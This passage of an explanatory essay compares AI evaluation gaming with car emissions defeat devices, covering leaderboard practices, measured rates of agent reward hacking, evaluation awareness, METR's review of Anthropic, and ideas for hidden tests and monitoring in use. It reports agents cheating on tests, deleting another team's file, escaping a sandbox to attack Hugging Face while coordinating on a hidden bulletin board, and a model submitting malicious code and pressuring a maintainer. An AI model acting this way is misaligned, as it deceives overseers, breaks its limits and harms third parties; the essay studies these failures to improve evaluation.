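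The leaderboard's organisers disputed the findings. Ion Stoica, a co-founder, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that the paper contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The organisers said that a developer who submitted fewer versions than another was not being treated unfairly, and they saw no sense in showing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. That is a good reason to delay publishing a score, but a weak one for letting the developer discard it. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions each developer could test at once, for example to three.

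### Agents that cheat

In the Arena, the developers exploited the test. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can also cheat without its developer's help. When the agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, researchers call this reward hacking.

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Gray Swan writes the test's 25 scenarios itself and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file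 that another team was using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 25 scenarios. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a difference of two or three points between models may be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent can't be. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating considerably, just as the one clean diesel in the European road tests showed that cleaner cars were possible.

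Gray Swan names the models and publishes the results for free, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Since the scenarios are secret, other testers can't repeat the test exactly, though they can check whether the models rank in roughly the same order on their own scenarios.

Cheating also distorts tests of what models can do, because an agent that looks up the answer gets credit for solving the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates in the institute's cybersecurity tests, which ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some agents searched the internet for a published solution, and others attacked systems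 that were not part of the task.

The institute's staff check the agents' runs by hand before publishing a capability result. Asking the models whether they cheated is not enough, because their answers and written reasoning did not always reveal it.

Such cheating can also do damage outside the test, because AI agents, unlike a car with a defeat device, can break into other systems to look for the answers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

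### METR inside Anthropic

Some questions can't be answered by testing a product. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, had to see Anthropic's internal records to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Investigators likewise had to see Daihatsu's internal records to find the false entries in its test reports.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors interviewed about 15 employees and studied staffing, computing power and the test scores of released and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

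METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, so the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

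Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

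Those terms are much better than a sponsor's right to suppress a whole study, which the German carmakers had over the monkey experiment. But they leave the public relying on METR's judgement. After an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had also acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

The access still produced information that no test of a public model could have. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

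In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It gave its expectations of future models as the reason, so METR's review may not have prompted the decision.

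### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave better for evaluators than for everyone else, which would make its test results misleadingly good.

Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of conversations and tasks and asking which ones came from tests. Joe Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 records in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given a random record from a test and another from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the people in the study reached 92 percent. That model is now old, and the study measured only whether models could recognise tests, not whether they behaved differently in them.

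Newer evidence on behaviour comes from a UK AI Security Institute test that went wrong in July 2026. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, said that no harm resulted.

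One explanation is that the model took the maintainer for a fictional character in an exercise. The institute tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and, in some replays, telling the model that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

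This result makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that suspects a test may not believe the test's instructions about the target. It also shows that a model's stated view of what is right can be a poor guide to what it will do.

The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may have held back because they recognised the scenario, in which case the improvement would not carry over to ordinary use. Counting how often models mention a test can't settle this, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

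### How this differs from a defeat device

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to recognise official tests. Domke could find the code, and the company's e-mails showed who had approved it.

An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If a model is rewarded in training for behaving well in artificial scenarios, it may learn to behave well in scenarios that look artificial. The developer may not know that the tendency exists. An evaluator who found it would have shown that the model has a problem, but not that the company cheated.

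The definition of a defeat device that Cockerill applied in London depends on purpose. It would be a poor fit for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because that tendency can emerge by accident and still have the same effect. Rules for AI would therefore need to cover the difference in behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it.

AI evaluators also lack a standard like the NOx limit, against which the West Virginia engineers could compare their readings. There is no legal limit on cheating by AI agents and no agreed way to count it.

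The figures in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) show how much the method of counting matters. The American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records from a set of cybersecurity tasks, and another study had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes under normal instructions. The studies used different models, tasks and denominators, so the differences between these percentages do not show that cheating became more common.

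Instructions changed the result too. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more. Emissions regulators fix the speed and temperature of a test because these also affect the result. AI evaluators would have to agree on the instructions, the tools and the definition of cheating before a legal limit could mean much.

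### What hidden tests could show

A hidden test prevents developers from preparing for particular questions, which solves the problem created by OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath answers. It works like IIHS's random choice of which side of the roof to test. If a model scored much lower on a hidden test than on an equally difficult public one, that would suggest the developer had tailored the model to the public test.

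Evaluators can't keep their questions secret once they use them on a hosted model, because the provider receives every question. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could arrange not to keep testers' data before a release, if technically feasible. An evaluator without such an arrangement should assume a question may no longer be secret after its first use, and keep some questions unused for later tests.

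Secrecy alone doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, because a new scenario can still look artificial. The made-up company may have too few employees, or the chance to misbehave may be too convenient. CARB dealt with a similar problem by building a cycle that Volkswagen's software did not recognise. An AI evaluator can build scenarios from records of real work, then add or remove signs of a test and compare the results. If the model behaves worse without those signs, the evaluator has found a gap like the one between a car's laboratory and road emissions.

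If the model behaves the same way in both versions of a scenario, the evaluator learns less than if its behaviour had changed, because the model may be consistent or may have recognised both versions as tests. CARB could measure a car in traffic and be certain that it was in ordinary use, but an evaluator who builds a scenario can't be certain that the model will take it for ordinary use. A more capable model may also notice details that the evaluator has missed.

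### What monitoring in use could show

The nearest AI equivalent of roadside exhaust sensors is to study what agents do for real customers, when there is no test to recognise.

Outsiders have begun by studying public reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described on websites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated about 41 percent of them as causing no real damage and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and used some deception.

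These collections show that misbehaviour happens outside tests, but not how often, because they don't record how many tasks the agents carried out in total. A popular model can also attract more complaints than an obscure one that behaves worse. Spritmonitor avoided this problem because its drivers recorded every refill, not just those that showed disappointing fuel consumption.

Users also can't report what they don't notice. An agent that deletes a colleague's file will probably prompt a complaint, but one that fakes a test result may not. The reports therefore probably overrepresent obvious misbehaviour and miss some of the deception that evaluators most want to find.

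Developers hold much better evidence, because they can analyse activity on their own systems. If they let an outside evaluator study a random sample of that activity with customers' details removed, the evaluator could estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work and compare that with the rate in tests. The sample would have to be random because a developer that chose the records could leave out the worst ones. Customers would also have to accept the loss of privacy, whereas drivers hardly notice theirs when they pass a roadside sensor.

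Even complete records would reveal little about a danger that arises only in situations the model hasn't yet encountered. A model might behave well in millions of ordinary tasks but badly when it first has a chance to disable its own monitoring. Remote sensing worked for diesels because they emitted too much NOx on almost every trip, and each car did only a little harm before anyone measured it. For an AI model that could do great harm in a single incident, monitoring in use can supplement tests before release but can't replace them.
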